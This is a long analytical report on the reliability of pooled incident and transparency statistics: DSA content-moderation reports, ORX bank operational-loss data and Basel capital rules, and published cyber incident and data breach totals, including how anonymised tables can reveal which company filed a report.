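The exemption for bulk advertising might again explain some of the gaps, but it cannot explain a surplus. Snapchat reported 2,961 decisions that followed notices of illegal content from the public, while the database contained 1,755,538. Snapchat may have classified ordinary user complaints as such notices in the database but counted them elsewhere in its report. Even if all those records were counted as own-initiative decisions, the database would have only about 2.4 million such decisions, compared with 19.8 million in the report.

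LinkedIn and Pinterest said that when content breaks both the law and their own rules, they report only the rule breach. Snapchat and TikTok said they base all own-initiative decisions on their rules, although TikTok sent more than a hundred records of illegal content. A low number of decisions about "illegal" content is therefore very weak evidence of how much of it a platform found.

Some platforms also failed to follow the template. YouTube supplied a link to a PDF instead of its user numbers, and TikTok used country codes for some languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave the accuracy of their automated systems by country instead of by language, though Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content.

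When a report and the database disagree, Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which figure is right, or whether the cause is an error or a different reading of the rules. The size of the gaps is still strong evidence that nobody should use the database to compare all eight platforms without further checks.

### How to check a report

Instagram's first four reports, which predate the template, show how a reader can find the likely cause of a mismatch. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared them with one another and with the database.

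Start with the dates. Instagram reported 9.5 million account terminations in its first report, but the database had only about 110,000. The report covered April 25 to September 30, 2023, and the database opened on September 25, so this comparison says nothing about missing records. Later periods give a fairer test:

| Instagram report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database as a share of the report |
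|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 59% |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 70% |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 128% |

The change from a shortfall to a surplus suggests that Instagram changed how it counted or labelled terminations, or that the two figures cover different dates. If Instagram had only left one kind of termination out of the database, there should have been a shortfall each time.

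The total also depends on whether the reader counts records by the date of the decision or the date they reached the database. In late 2025, half of X's records arrived more than 30 days after the decision, and X sent nothing on 52 days. If the delay is steady, a count by arrival date includes some decisions from before the period and misses a similar number from the end. But if a platform clears a backlog, the count can be badly wrong.

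The next step is to add up the categories. Instagram reported 76.3 million removals in its first report, but the named categories added up to only 4.9 million. The other 71.4 million, or 94%, had no specific category. In its second report, Instagram added a category for spam, which accounted for 29.6 million removals, and the number without a specific category fell to 1.4 million. Spam therefore probably made up most of the uncategorized removals in the first report.

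A new, merged or renamed category can also create a false trend, so it helps to compare the definitions before the totals. Instagram's total removals fell by 67% between its second and third reports, but removals other than spam fell by only 6%, from 7.4 million to 6.9 million. The fall in the total must therefore have come almost entirely from spam, though Instagram did not explain it in its reports. There may have been less spam, or Instagram may have begun blocking it before anyone could post it.

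Between the third and fourth reports, notices of illegal content and non-spam removals both fell by 49%. These matching falls would make sense if the fourth report covered only about half as many months, so a reader should check the lengths of the reporting periods before looking for a change in policy.

Categories also have to mean the same thing on each platform. Two quick tests are to look for implausibly uniform values, such as X's synthetic media, and to check how often a platform chooses "other". Meta gave "other" as the content type in more than 75% of its records in late 2025, and the explanatory text showed that these were accounts. Trujillo and colleagues want the database to distinguish more clearly between decisions about accounts and decisions about posts.

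Exposure figures can also be checked. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Even after adding every Dutch business and a typical month's foreign tourists, the researchers reached only 28.5 million. Google complained that the Commission had given no precise guidance on counting users, and said privacy protections can make it count the same person twice on different devices. But its figures were for signed-in users, who should be easier to recognise.

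### Error rates and appeals

The harmonised reports contain three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all items that the system classified correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged. A system can have high accuracy and still miss almost all rule-breaking items.

For content other than advertisements, YouTube reported 98.92% accuracy, 86.35% precision and 0.15% recall. These figures are consistent if about 1.08% of the items broke the rules. Out of a million items, 10,800 would then be violations, and the system would flag about 16 of them, along with two or three harmless items. Its accuracy would still be almost 99% because most items would be harmless and correctly left unflagged.

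YouTube's system may not be as bad as implied by the lower recall figure. Its recall for advertisements was 99.96%, and such a large difference could mean that YouTube measured the two figures in different ways. The difference is a reason to ask YouTube which items it tested and how it found the violations its software missed.

Before the template, companies could also choose how to measure errors. Instagram reported an "overturn rate" of 8.4% for automated decisions, while TikTok reported an error rate of 1.4%. The two companies were not necessarily measuring the same thing, so TikTok's lower figure does not show that its software was better.

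Appeals provide another check, but the reversal rate depends on whether it is calculated from appeals or from all removals. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 200 removals, and the platform restores 80 posts. It could truthfully report that 40% of appeals succeeded or that it reversed only 0.8% of its removals, although the real error rate is 10%. Readers need the numbers of removals, appeals and reversals, and even these do not reveal mistakes that nobody appealed.

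A low success rate for appeals can also mean that the appeals process is poor. *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple reversed eight account terminations after 370 appeals, or about 2%. Apple may have been right in nearly every case, or it may rarely reverse its decisions even when they are wrong. An independent review would help show which.

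Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviews individual moderation decisions. It disagreed with the platforms in more than 1,700 cases, according to *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026). These cases are good evidence that platforms make mistakes, but they don't show how common mistakes are, because users choose which cases to send and probably choose those they expect to win.

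### What a large number of removals means

Suppose 100,000 posts on a platform break its rules one year and moderators remove half of them. The next year, only 50,000 posts break the rules and moderators remove them all. The platform reports 50,000 removals in both years, although the number of rule-breaking posts has halved and the share removed has doubled. The total could rise because the platform has more users, bans something new or wrongly removes more posts.

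The type of content also affects what a total means. Google Shopping supplied 52% of the records that Kaushal and colleagues studied, but its most common reason for a decision was promotional text on a product image. Its large share of the records doesn't show that it was the most dangerous service in Europe.

Pinterest sent the database about two records per monthly user in the second half of 2025, compared with roughly one per user for TikTok and one for every 300 users for LinkedIn. In the database's first months, Pinterest had sent about one for every two users. The increase might reflect a change in what Pinterest counts. Its users save copies of the same image to many boards, so a single judgement about an image could produce thousands of records. Half of Pinterest's decisions also came more than a year after the content appeared, which suggests it may have been cleaning up old material.

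To find out whether users see less harmful content, a platform could have reviewers check a random sample of the posts people view. The share that breaks the rules would not automatically rise when moderators remove more posts, but the platform would have to keep its rules and the reviewers' standards constant.

### Penalties for faulty reports

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, including the rules on transparency reports and statements of reasons. When Sekwenz and colleagues published their study in July 2025, the Commission had not announced a specific breach of those rules in its investigations of Instagram, TikTok, X or AliExpress. Its first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

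On December 2, 2026, the European Commission met with very large platforms and national authorities to discuss the inconsistencies. According to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, the participants said they were committed to publishing the most accurate data possible.

Trujillo and colleagues propose that software check each report against the template before publication. This would catch wrong language codes and missing tables, but not missing records. The Commission could address those by requiring platforms to reconcile their report totals with the database, as accountants do with financial records. A platform with 20 million decisions in its report might subtract 17 million that are exempt as spam and 500,000 that it has not yet uploaded. The database should then contain 2.5 million records, and the auditor could test each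 subtraction against the platform's logs.

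## Pooling loss reports across banks

A large platform makes millions of moderation decisions every half-year, so it can calculate almost any rate from its own records. A single bank has too few of its worst losses to do the same. If a type of disaster strikes the average bank once in 50 years, a bank with ten years of records has an 82% chance of never having seen one. Eighty such banks have 800 years of combined experience and would expect about 16 cases. Pooling helps banks for the same reason it helped the three makers of infusion pumps.

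The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition covers fraud, computer failures, misdirected payments and fines for mis-selling, but not poor strategy or a damaged reputation. The most famous operational loss is probably the £827 million that Nick Leeson, a trader for Barings Bank in Singapore, lost through unauthorised trades. The bank collapsed as a result in 1995.

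### How ORX pools losses

ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, is a non-profit that banks founded in 2002 to share records of such losses. It began with 12 banks. *ORX seeks to double membership*, an early trade-press article, reports that ORX's chairman, Joe Sabatini of JP Morgan, thought it needed 20 to 30. In 2026 ORX charges £47,250 a year plus a joining fee of £59,500, and accepts only financial firms that can supply data in its format.

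ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011) require member banks to report every loss of at least €20,000, before subtracting anything they recover. Banks file every quarter, and each time they resend their whole history with any corrections. Losses with the same underlying cause count as one event, so a bank that rounds interest in its own favour and has to refund €10 to each of 50,000 customers reports one loss of €500,000.

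Each record includes the amount, the country, the line of business and one of seven main event types, such as internal fraud or technology failure. For losses of €10 million or more, the bank adds details such as the alleged causes. Members also report their gross income, which is the measure of exposure. A bank that leaves out its American losses must leave out its American income too, which avoids the mismatch that seems to affect OSHA's industry rates.

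ORX tests the data before releasing it. Under the 2011 standards, the accounting firm PwC relayed ORX's questions to the bank concerned and the bank's answers to ORX. ORX also expected each member to have its data independently reviewed every year. These checks can catch a misclassified fraud but are unlikely to catch one the bank never recorded.

Members of ORX submit their loss records and get everyone's in return, line by line and without names, along with reports that compare them with their peers, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*. To make members harder to identify, ORX converts countries into regions before returning the data and adds new members' past losses only when at least four banks are submitting history. A bank that leaves can't take its data with it.

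After its first five years, ORX had 36 members and 63,554 events worth €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events worth €674 billion. Much of that growth comes from additional members and years of data. Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but the total doesn't show that the severity of technology failures nearly tripled.

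### Press reports and supervisors' files

Banks and researchers can also use losses that became public, and supervisors collect their own data:

| | Press-based database | ORX | Supervisor's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses included | Those that reach the news, the courts or a regulator's website | Members' losses of €20,000 or more | Losses that banks must report by law |
| Is the bank named? | Usually | No | Yes, but only to the supervisor |
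| Main gap | Losses that banks settle quietly | Banks that are not members | Banks that are too small or in another country |

ORX also runs ORX News, a service based on press reports. Its records can describe what went wrong at a named bank, which helps in working out whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. They are a poor guide to how often losses occur, because the press will always report a €5 billion trading scandal but almost never a €50,000 payment error.

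EU supervisors currently receive mostly totals, but that may change. New EU categories divide the seven event types into 26 subtypes and add 15 attributes, for example to mark cyber risks. Tables with a total for every combination would be enormous. The European Banking Authority's proposal, *Revisions to the ITS on supervisory reporting* (2026), would instead have larger banks report individual losses twice a year, starting with the second half of 2027. Each new loss above €20,000 gets its own row in the draft form, according to PwC's *EBA Simplification Package*. The report would then resemble a batch of individual incident reports, and supervisors could add up the rows as needed.

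German banks' trade associations doubt that this is simpler. In July 2026 they questioned several of the new fields, including the identification number for each event, according to *EBA Simplification Package*, a summary by the accounting firm BDO. That number seems worth keeping, because banks often revise a reported loss for years, and without a stable number a supervisor could mistake a correction for a new loss.

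### Estimating a year that comes once in a thousand

Pooled data became important because of Basel II, the international capital rules of 2004. Capital is the funding, mainly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the "advanced measurement approach", a bank could calculate its own capital requirement for operational risk if its supervisor approved the model. The model had to estimate the annual loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000. No bank had nearly enough data of its own to do this, so the rules also required banks to use data on losses elsewhere, experts' scenarios and an assessment of their internal controls.

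The Basel Committee pooled data itself to see what banks were losing. In its 2002 exercise, 89 banks reported 47,269 losses from the previous year, worth about €7.8 billion. In 2008, 121 banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. The average loss was about €165,000 in the first exercise and €5,600 in the second, but these averages aren't directly comparable. The first exercise had a minimum of €10,000, while many banks included much smaller losses in the second.

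The 2008 exercise also showed that the typical bank on the advanced approach held capital equal to about 11% of its gross income, compared with 15% under the simplest approach. Banks on the advanced approach may have been safer, or their models may have underestimated the capital they needed.

In *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) showed how much loss estimates depend on the choice of model. They applied two methods to the same data, more than 700,000 ORX losses from 74 large banks, to estimate the group's total losses in a one-in-1,000 year. A formula based on the average and spread of losses gave €57 billion, or 5.7% of gross income. A more elaborate method, which fitted separate distributions to the number and size of losses and then combined them, gave €117 billion, or 11.8%.

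Banks also had to judge whether different kinds of loss tend to be high at the same time. Suppose that annual losses from fraud and from computer failures each have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of €100 million. The standard deviation of the total is €145 million if the correlation between them is 5%, €161 million if it is 30%, and €200 million if they always rise and fall together. A bank that assumes a low correlation therefore needs less capital.

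Studies differ on how strongly operational losses are correlated. Cope and Antonini, in *Observed correlations and dependencies among operational losses in the ORX consortium database*, found little sign of strong correlations in quarterly totals, and only slight evidence that extreme losses coincide. Abdymomunov and Ergen (2016), in *Correlations and Systemic Risk in Operational Losses of the U.S. Banking Industry*, used data from American supervisors to study the largest losses within each bank. The median correlation for the main types of risk was around 30%, and at some banks it exceeded 50%. Both studies may be right, since they measured different things at different banks, but the second is more relevant to capital because capital is meant for extreme years.

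In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the one-in-1,000 standard with the data they had, and called many of the problems "insurmountable". According to *Operational risk dependencies*, regulators eventually abandoned the standard because the models were complex, the results were hard to compare, and losses after the financial crisis often exceeded the capital that banks had been required to hold.

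### What the standardised approach kept

In December 2017 the Basel Committee replaced the models with one formula:

capital = business component × loss multiplier

loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual losses ÷ business component)^0.8)

The business component depends on the business indicator, a measure of the bank's income and activity. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion has a business component of €270 million. If its own losses averaged €18 million a year over the past ten years, the multiplier is 1 and the bank needs €270 million. If they averaged €36 million, the multiplier is 1.24 and it needs €335 million.

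Other banks' losses no longer enter the calculation. Countries can also remove a bank's own losses by fixing the multiplier at 1, as the EU has done. But an EU bank with a business indicator above €750 million must still keep ten years of loss data, according to the EBA's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025). Supervisors use the data to judge how well the bank manages its risks.

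Ignoring loss history discards information about a bank's risk. Curti and Migueis, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, found that past losses help to predict a bank's exposure to extreme ones, and that the number of past losses is particularly informative. But a bank that needs more capital after every recorded loss has a reason to record fewer, much like an employer that could lose a contract over its injury rate. Fixing the multiplier removes that incentive and probably leads banks to report their losses more honestly.

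### Fitting a large bank's loss to a small bank

A small bank that wants to learn from a giant's €100 million fraud has to decide how large the same fraud would have been at a bank of its own size. Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa, in *Is The Size Of An Operational Loss Related To Firm Size?*, proposed this relationship:

loss = revenue^a × all other factors

If a is 1, a bank with twice the revenue has losses twice as large, other things being equal. If a is 0, size makes no difference. To transfer a loss from one bank to another, multiply it by the ratio of their revenues raised to the power a. Suppose that the giant has revenue of €20 billion and the small bank has €1 billion:

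| Value of a | Calculation | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 million × (1/20)^0 | €100 million |
| 0.15 | €100 million × (1/20)^0.15 | €64 million |
| 0.23 | €100 million × (1/20)^0.23 | €50 million |
| 0.5 | €100 million × (1/20)^0.5 | €22 million |
| 1 | €100 million × (1/20)^1 | €5 million |

Shih and his co-authors, consultants at PwC, estimated *a* at 0.15 with one statistical method and 0.23 with another. Shrinking the loss in proportion to revenue would therefore make it far too small. But revenue explained only about 5% of the variation in loss size. They suspected that the type of business, the quality of management and internal controls accounted for most of the rest. So even if 0.23 is the right value, €50 million is only a central estimate in a very wide range.

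The true value of *a* may also be higher, because databases leave out small losses. If a type of error usually costs a small bank €10,000 and a large one €40,000, a database with a €20,000 minimum includes the large bank's typical errors but only the small bank's unusually expensive ones, so the two banks look more alike than they are. Cope and Labbi developed a correction for this in their study of ORX data, *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators*. They also tested whether size and region affect small, typical and very large losses differently, since one value of *a* may not fit them all.

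Ganegoda and Evans, in *A scaling model for severity of operational losses using generalized additive models* (2012), also allowed for reporting thresholds and concluded that a bank's size matters a good deal, especially for extreme losses. They found that the "tail index" can be below 1 at very large banks. With a tail index of 0.8, losses above €2 billion are 57% as common as losses above €1 billion. Because doubling the loss threshold less than halves the number of losses above it, the average loss keeps rising as more data arrive and never levels off.

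The small bank also has to adjust the frequency, as Dahen and Dionne (2010) did in *Scaling models for the severity and frequency of external operational loss data*. If the giant suffers such a fraud once in ten years and frequency is proportional to revenue, the small bank should expect one in 200 years. With a at 0.23, the expected cost is €10 million a year for the giant and €250,000 for the small bank, or 0.05% and 0.025% of revenue. Even a weak link between size and severity thus means that giants lose more per euro of revenue. Similarly, Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, found that the largest US banking groups lost more per dollar of assets than other large ones.

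### Losses that take years to appear

ORX records when a loss occurred, when the bank discovered it and when it entered the accounts. Aldasoro and colleagues calculated the average delays:

| Type of event | Days until discovery | Days until it entered the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Improper business practices, such as mis-selling | 566 | 827 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 448 |
| Errors in transactions and processing | 254 | 397 |
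| Technology failures | 77 | 139 |
| All events | 251 | 435 |

Internal fraud takes a long time to find because the culprits hide it, and mis-selling often leads to years of litigation. The real delays are probably longer, since the calculation can't include losses that nobody has discovered yet.

The date used to sort losses can change the apparent history of a crisis. Losses as a share of income peaked in 2009 by date of discovery but in 2011 by date of recognition in the accounts, while much of the misconduct behind them dated from before or during the financial crisis. Recent periods are also incomplete when losses are sorted by date of occurrence, so Aldasoro and colleagues cut off their data at the end of 2017, although they had some records up to early 2019.

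This is a reason for caution about a recent fall in losses. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* puts members' losses for 2024 at €13.8 billion, compared with an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years, and suggests that banks have become better at managing risk. But most of the fall came from business practices, the slowest category in the table, and from processing errors, which take more than a year on average to enter the accounts. Mis-selling in January 2024 would not, on average, enter the accounts until April 2026, so the losses for 2024 would barely reflect any worsening in banks' behaviour that year.

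### A few huge losses and a select membership

In 2021 the ten largest losses came to €5.9 billion, or 29% of ORX members' total, according to Financial IT. The average loss that year was €236,717, which implies about 86,000 losses. Without the top ten, the average would have been about €168,000. Over six years the ten largest made up 20% to 40% of the total, so a year-to-year change may depend on a few court settlements. It helps to publish the number of losses, the median, and the total with and without the largest cases.

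Cyber losses show the same problem within a category. Aldasoro and colleagues found that cyber losses were a small share of all operational losses but could account for up to a third of the estimate for an extreme year. This figure is approximate because the categories did not identify cyber losses, and the researchers had to infer them from other event types.

One contributor can also distort the average count. Central Banking's *Op risk incidents average over 100 a year among central banks* (2026) gives an average of 111 incidents across 31 respondents, but one of them reported 1,000. The average for the other 30 was 82, and the median for the whole group was 53. The bank with 1,000 incidents may be badly run, or it may record every minor fault.

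ORX's members also differ from typical banks. They can afford the fees and have systems that record losses in a standard format, and many are very large. Careful recording could make them look worse than banks outside the pool, though they could also be safer because they manage risk well. Because the membership has changed over time, Aldasoro and colleagues divided losses by members' total income before looking for trends. That adjusts for the amount of business in the pool but not for the kind of bank that joins. Within the pool, smaller banks took longer to discover their losses and enter them in the accounts. If that is also true of small banks outside it, having no recorded losses is weaker evidence of safety at one of those banks than at a large member.

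## Publishing statistics from confidential reports

ORX shares its loss records only with its members. Cybersecurity and privacy authorities also collect confidential reports, but they publish totals. Companies get confidentiality in exchange for reporting, and the public learns some of what the authorities have learned.

A company that reports a break-in reveals its own weak points, which could help attackers and customers' lawyers. Reporting is compulsory under the three schemes below, but a company still decides whether an incident was serious enough to report and how frankly to describe it. Confidentiality should make companies more honest in both decisions, though this is hard to test because no country runs the same scheme both with and without it.

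### From filing to publication

The EU's NIS2 directive covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and public administration. National authorities send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology failures and cyberattacks at financial firms, and the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) for banking, insurance and securities markets publish the results. In Australia, organisations must report breaches of personal data that are likely to cause serious harm, according to *Part 4 Notifiable Data Breach (NDB) scheme* from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator.

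| | NIS2 | DORA | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a single report | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 | Within four hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of learning of it, with two later reports | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |
| Who receives it | National authority or computer emergency team | National financial supervisor | The OAIC and the people affected |
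| Next step | Each country sends ENISA a summary every three months | Supervisors forward the reports to the ESAs | The OAIC compiles the figures itself |
| What the public sees | Online dashboard of quarterly and yearly totals | Yearly report | Online dashboard, updated twice a year |

In mid-June 2026, ENISA's dashboard showed 857 significant incidents for 2025 and 898 for the first three months of 2026. The total including less serious incidents, threats and near misses rose from 1,508 in 2024 to 1,954 in 2025. Incidents with a malicious cause rose from 466 to 941 while system failures fell from 753 to 447, a change that no hospital or power company could have discovered from its own reports.

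The cause is much harder to identify. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team complains that ENISA mixes reports made under different laws and that countries introduced NIS2 at different times. Some countries may also report much smaller incidents than others. In Austria, voluntary reports involve malicious activity far more often than compulsory ones, so a change in the mix of reports could look like a surge in attacks. Lendl doesn't think the totals are fit for making decisions.

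Part of the rise in incidents reported to ENISA probably comes from wider reporting rules. Incidents affecting public administration rose by 471, from 60 to 531, while the total for all sectors rose by less than that. NIS2 added public administration to the sectors that must report, so similar incidents probably happened before without reaching ENISA. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) also attributes part of a 70% rise in Belgian notifications to stricter reporting rules. New reporters can't explain the fall in system failures, but some of it may come from digital infrastructure, which includes telecoms, where incidents dropped from 409 to 240. Later figures should be easier to compare because EU countries, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common reporting templates in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security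 Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting*.

The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents at financial firms, or 0.18 per firm. Failures at other organisations, such as software suppliers, caused 29% of them. A bank whose payments stop can trace the fault to its own supplier, but only pooled reports show how often this happens across the industry.

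Every affected firm files its own report, so the 3,383 incidents can include the same event many times. If many small banks share a supplier, one fault can produce dozens of major incidents. The ESAs left out about 15% of notified incidents because no final report had arrived by February 5, 2026. Complicated incidents probably take longest to investigate, so the published figures may understate how serious incidents are. Almost 60% of incidents affected no clients or fewer than 1,000. Firms reported no costs for almost 40%, though the ESAs suspect that some forgot to count staff time. Some firms also entered dates in the field for the amount of money recovered.

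Australia had 1,205 data breach notifications in 2025, up 8% from 1,112 in 2024, according to OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. Of these, 716 involved malicious or criminal activity, and health providers sent 225, more than any other sector. Published statistics can also show that one type of breach is rising while the total falls. In the first half of 2025, notifications fell by 10%, but the number caused by staff mistakes rose significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Fewer data breaches in Australia, but human error now a bigger threat*. A clinic that emailed a patient's file to the wrong address would not have known that such mistakes were becoming more common.

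In October 2026 OAIC (2026) announced a further rise. *Mega breaches nearly triple as health sector tops Australia's data breach count* (Sanjose, 2026) reports that the number of breaches affecting over a million people rose from four to 11. If the two periods were equally long and the risk had not changed, at least 11 of the 15 would fall in the later period about 6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation but cannot be ruled out. The calculation also assumes that the breaches are independent, but several organisations may notify the regulator about the same incident (OAIC, *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024*, 2024).

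### How identities leak

Removing companies' names does not always make a table anonymous. Suppose that an agency hides every count below five and publishes these figures:

| Sector | January to June | July to December | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Health | 22 | 25 | 47 |
| Transport | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Water | Hidden | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 48 | 60 | 108 |

A reader can find the hidden number by subtracting the other sectors from the total:

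48 − 14 − 22 − 9 = 3

The agency could hide the 9 for transport as well, but a reader could still recover both numbers by subtracting each sector's July to December figure from its row total (21 − 12 = 9 for transport and 9 − 6 = 3 for water). To prevent this, the agency also has to hide both July to December figures, so it removes four numbers to protect one. Statisticians call the extra deletions complementary suppression.

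Hiding small counts doesn't protect confidentiality if a large count comes from very few companies. Suppose three companies run a country's satellite networks. Company A reports 16 incidents, B reports three and C reports one. The agency publishes the total of 20, well above its minimum for publication. Company B subtracts its own three and learns that its two competitors reported 17 between them. If B guesses that all 17 were A's, it will be wrong by only one.

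One safeguard, the p% rule, compares the largest contribution with what remains after removing the two largest:

(20 − 16 − 3) ÷ 16 = 6%

If the agency requires at least 10%, it must hide the total. But readers can identify companies from some tables without any arithmetic. This sector has only three companies, so a table showing that three lost customer data would reveal that all of them did. California's annual report on AI incidents may have the same problem, since very few companies develop frontier models.

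ENISA's dashboard, for example, lists one waste management incident for April to June 2025, which affected 760 users and lasted seven hours. These figures describe a single filing, and a reader could identify the organisation from a local news story.

Even totals for two incidents can reveal one company's figures. For July to September 2025, the dashboard has two incidents in the chemicals sector, with a total of 17 affected users, 14,400 hours and 244,800 user-hours. ENISA calculates user-hours by multiplying each incident's users by its duration. Since 17 × 14,400 is 244,800, one incident must account for all the users and hours. If one incident had affected ten users for 14,000 hours and the other had affected seven users for 400 hours, the total would have been only 142,800 user-hours.

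Readers can learn more about the same incident from other totals. Energy had 14,417 hours of disruption that quarter, and all sectors combined had 22,604. The chemicals and energy figures add up to more than the combined total, so the long incident must appear under both sectors. Only one category of cause, system failure, has enough hours to include it. But 14,400 hours is 600 days, so someone may well have entered minutes or seconds instead of hours. This doubtful entry makes up 42% of all the hours on the dashboard for 2025.

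Readers can also combine the statistics with public information to work out who filed a report. *Report reveals more mega breaches affecting Aussies* describes Australian figures for April to June 2019 that included a breach affecting more than ten million people. In the same quarter, Canva, an Australian design service, disclosed a breach of about 139 million accounts. Few breaches are that large, so the regulator's anonymous entry was very probably Canva's.

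Corrections to published counts can also reveal who filed a report. The OAIC first counted 532 notifications for the first half of 2025, and IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* gives 670 for the second half. Their sum, 1,202, is three below the later total for the year. The OAIC revises old figures as it assesses notifications, and a change of three in a national total is harmless. But if a small sector's count rises from four to five just after a company admits to an old breach, readers can guess whose report the regulator added.

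### What protection costs

A minimum cell size removes rare events, which may include the first signs of a new problem. The US Medicare agency generally hides counts from one to ten in the health data it releases. That rule would hide 32 of the 72 quarterly counts for the 18 sectors in ENISA's figures for 2025, before any complementary suppression. It would hide only four of the yearly counts.

Longer periods therefore preserve more categories, but they can hide a change within the year. In the invented table, water incidents doubled from three to six between the half-years, which the yearly total of nine does not show. Merging water with transport would keep the half-yearly figures, but the combined count would rise by only 50%, from 12 to 18, and a water company could not tell whether incidents had risen in its own sector. Merged categories work best when the organisations face similar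 risks, because a warning to one is then useful to the others.

Wide size bands, such as "over ten million people", protect exact numbers, but readers can't add the bands up to get a total. They also hide differences within a band, so a breach affecting 11 million people looks the same as Canva's much larger one.

Delayed release gives companies time to repair a weakness and makes it harder to match a table to a news story. But it also makes the statistics useless as an early warning. DORA took effect on January 17, 2025, and the public did not see totals that included that month's incidents until June 2026. Australia published its figures for July to December 2025 in July 2026. Authorities need a separate way to warn companies about an ongoing attack, and NIS2 allows them to tell the public about a particular incident when necessary.

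Lendl suggests that ENISA could draw an unlabelled line for each country, starting from the month NIS2 took effect there. Readers could then see whether reports usually jump after the law changes and whether one country dominates the total. ENISA does not currently publish national totals, although its chart of cross-border incidents names the reporting countries, including Lithuania with only one incident.

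Explaining a figure can help readers identify a firm behind it. The ESAs warn that the count for one small sector, which includes trade repositories and other providers of market data, is too high because a single firm applied the criteria differently for much of 2025. People who work in that sector may guess which firm it was. But without the warning, every other firm in the sector would have looked less reliable than it was.

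### Do the published figures change anything?

Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind said the OAIC's *Notifiable Data Breach statistics dashboard* was meant to help organisations learn from others' breaches. It lets them filter the figures by sector, cause and response time, but the number of people using those filters would not show whether anyone improved their security. The record total for 2025 coincided with a new guide to the reporting rules, which the OAIC linked to the growing number of organisations reporting. The ESAs plan to pursue overdue reports and pay more attention to suppliers. These responses are reasonable, but they don't show that there will be fewer incidents.

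Organisations may be reporting breaches faster. Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) describes an analysis by Adaca, a security firm, of almost 4,800 Australian breach notifications. The share of breaches that took more than 30 days to report fell from 27.4% in 2024 to 18.6% in the first half of 2026. Adaca's founder credits wider use of AI to detect incidents, though public statistics may have put pressure on slow organisations.

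Adaca also found that government bodies took an average of 108 days to notify the regulator, compared with three days in 11 other industries. This would be very useful to know, but it needs checking. According to the article, 38.4% of breaches in early 2026 were reported within ten days. If that figure covers all sectors, notifications from outside government could not have averaged three days in the same period, because government bodies have sent only about 8% of notifications since 2022.

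There is better evidence about publicity that names companies. In 2020 the economist Matthew Johnson studied OSHA press releases about employers that had broken safety rules. OSHA generally issued one when the penalty exceeded a set amount, so Johnson could compare cases just above and just below that amount. After a press release, other workplaces nearby complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in 2011 that US state laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. Neither study tested the effect of publishing anonymous totals, which put no particular company under pressure.

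### Should authorities publish named records?

Publishing records that name companies would let outsiders check an authority's totals and see whether a company keeps having the same problem. Customers could also consider a supplier's record. OSHA already names workplaces in its injury data, and NHTSA publishes individual crash reports that name the companies.

Individual records, even without names, can also distinguish one large attack from many small ones. EuRepoC, a research project that compiles cyber incidents from public sources, found in its *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* that the number of separate operations against EU targets fell slightly, while the number of targets affected rose. If every target filed its own report, a simple total would show only the rise. EuRepoC's database will, however, miss attacks that victims kept quiet.

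The best argument against naming companies is that they might report less, or let their lawyers remove everything useful from the report. Names could also penalise companies that are large or good at finding incidents. The ESAs think banks report so many incidents partly because they have had to do so since 2018 and detect problems quickly. If a weakness is still open, publishing it with the company's name would show attackers where to exploit it.

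An authority can instead publish individual accounts without names. NASA has done this since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who report safety problems in US aviation. Its staff remove identifying details, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Unlike a table of counts, the published accounts explain how things went wrong. One pilot's account is hard to trace because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes. But in a sector with only three companies, a description of the system that failed might be enough to identify the company.

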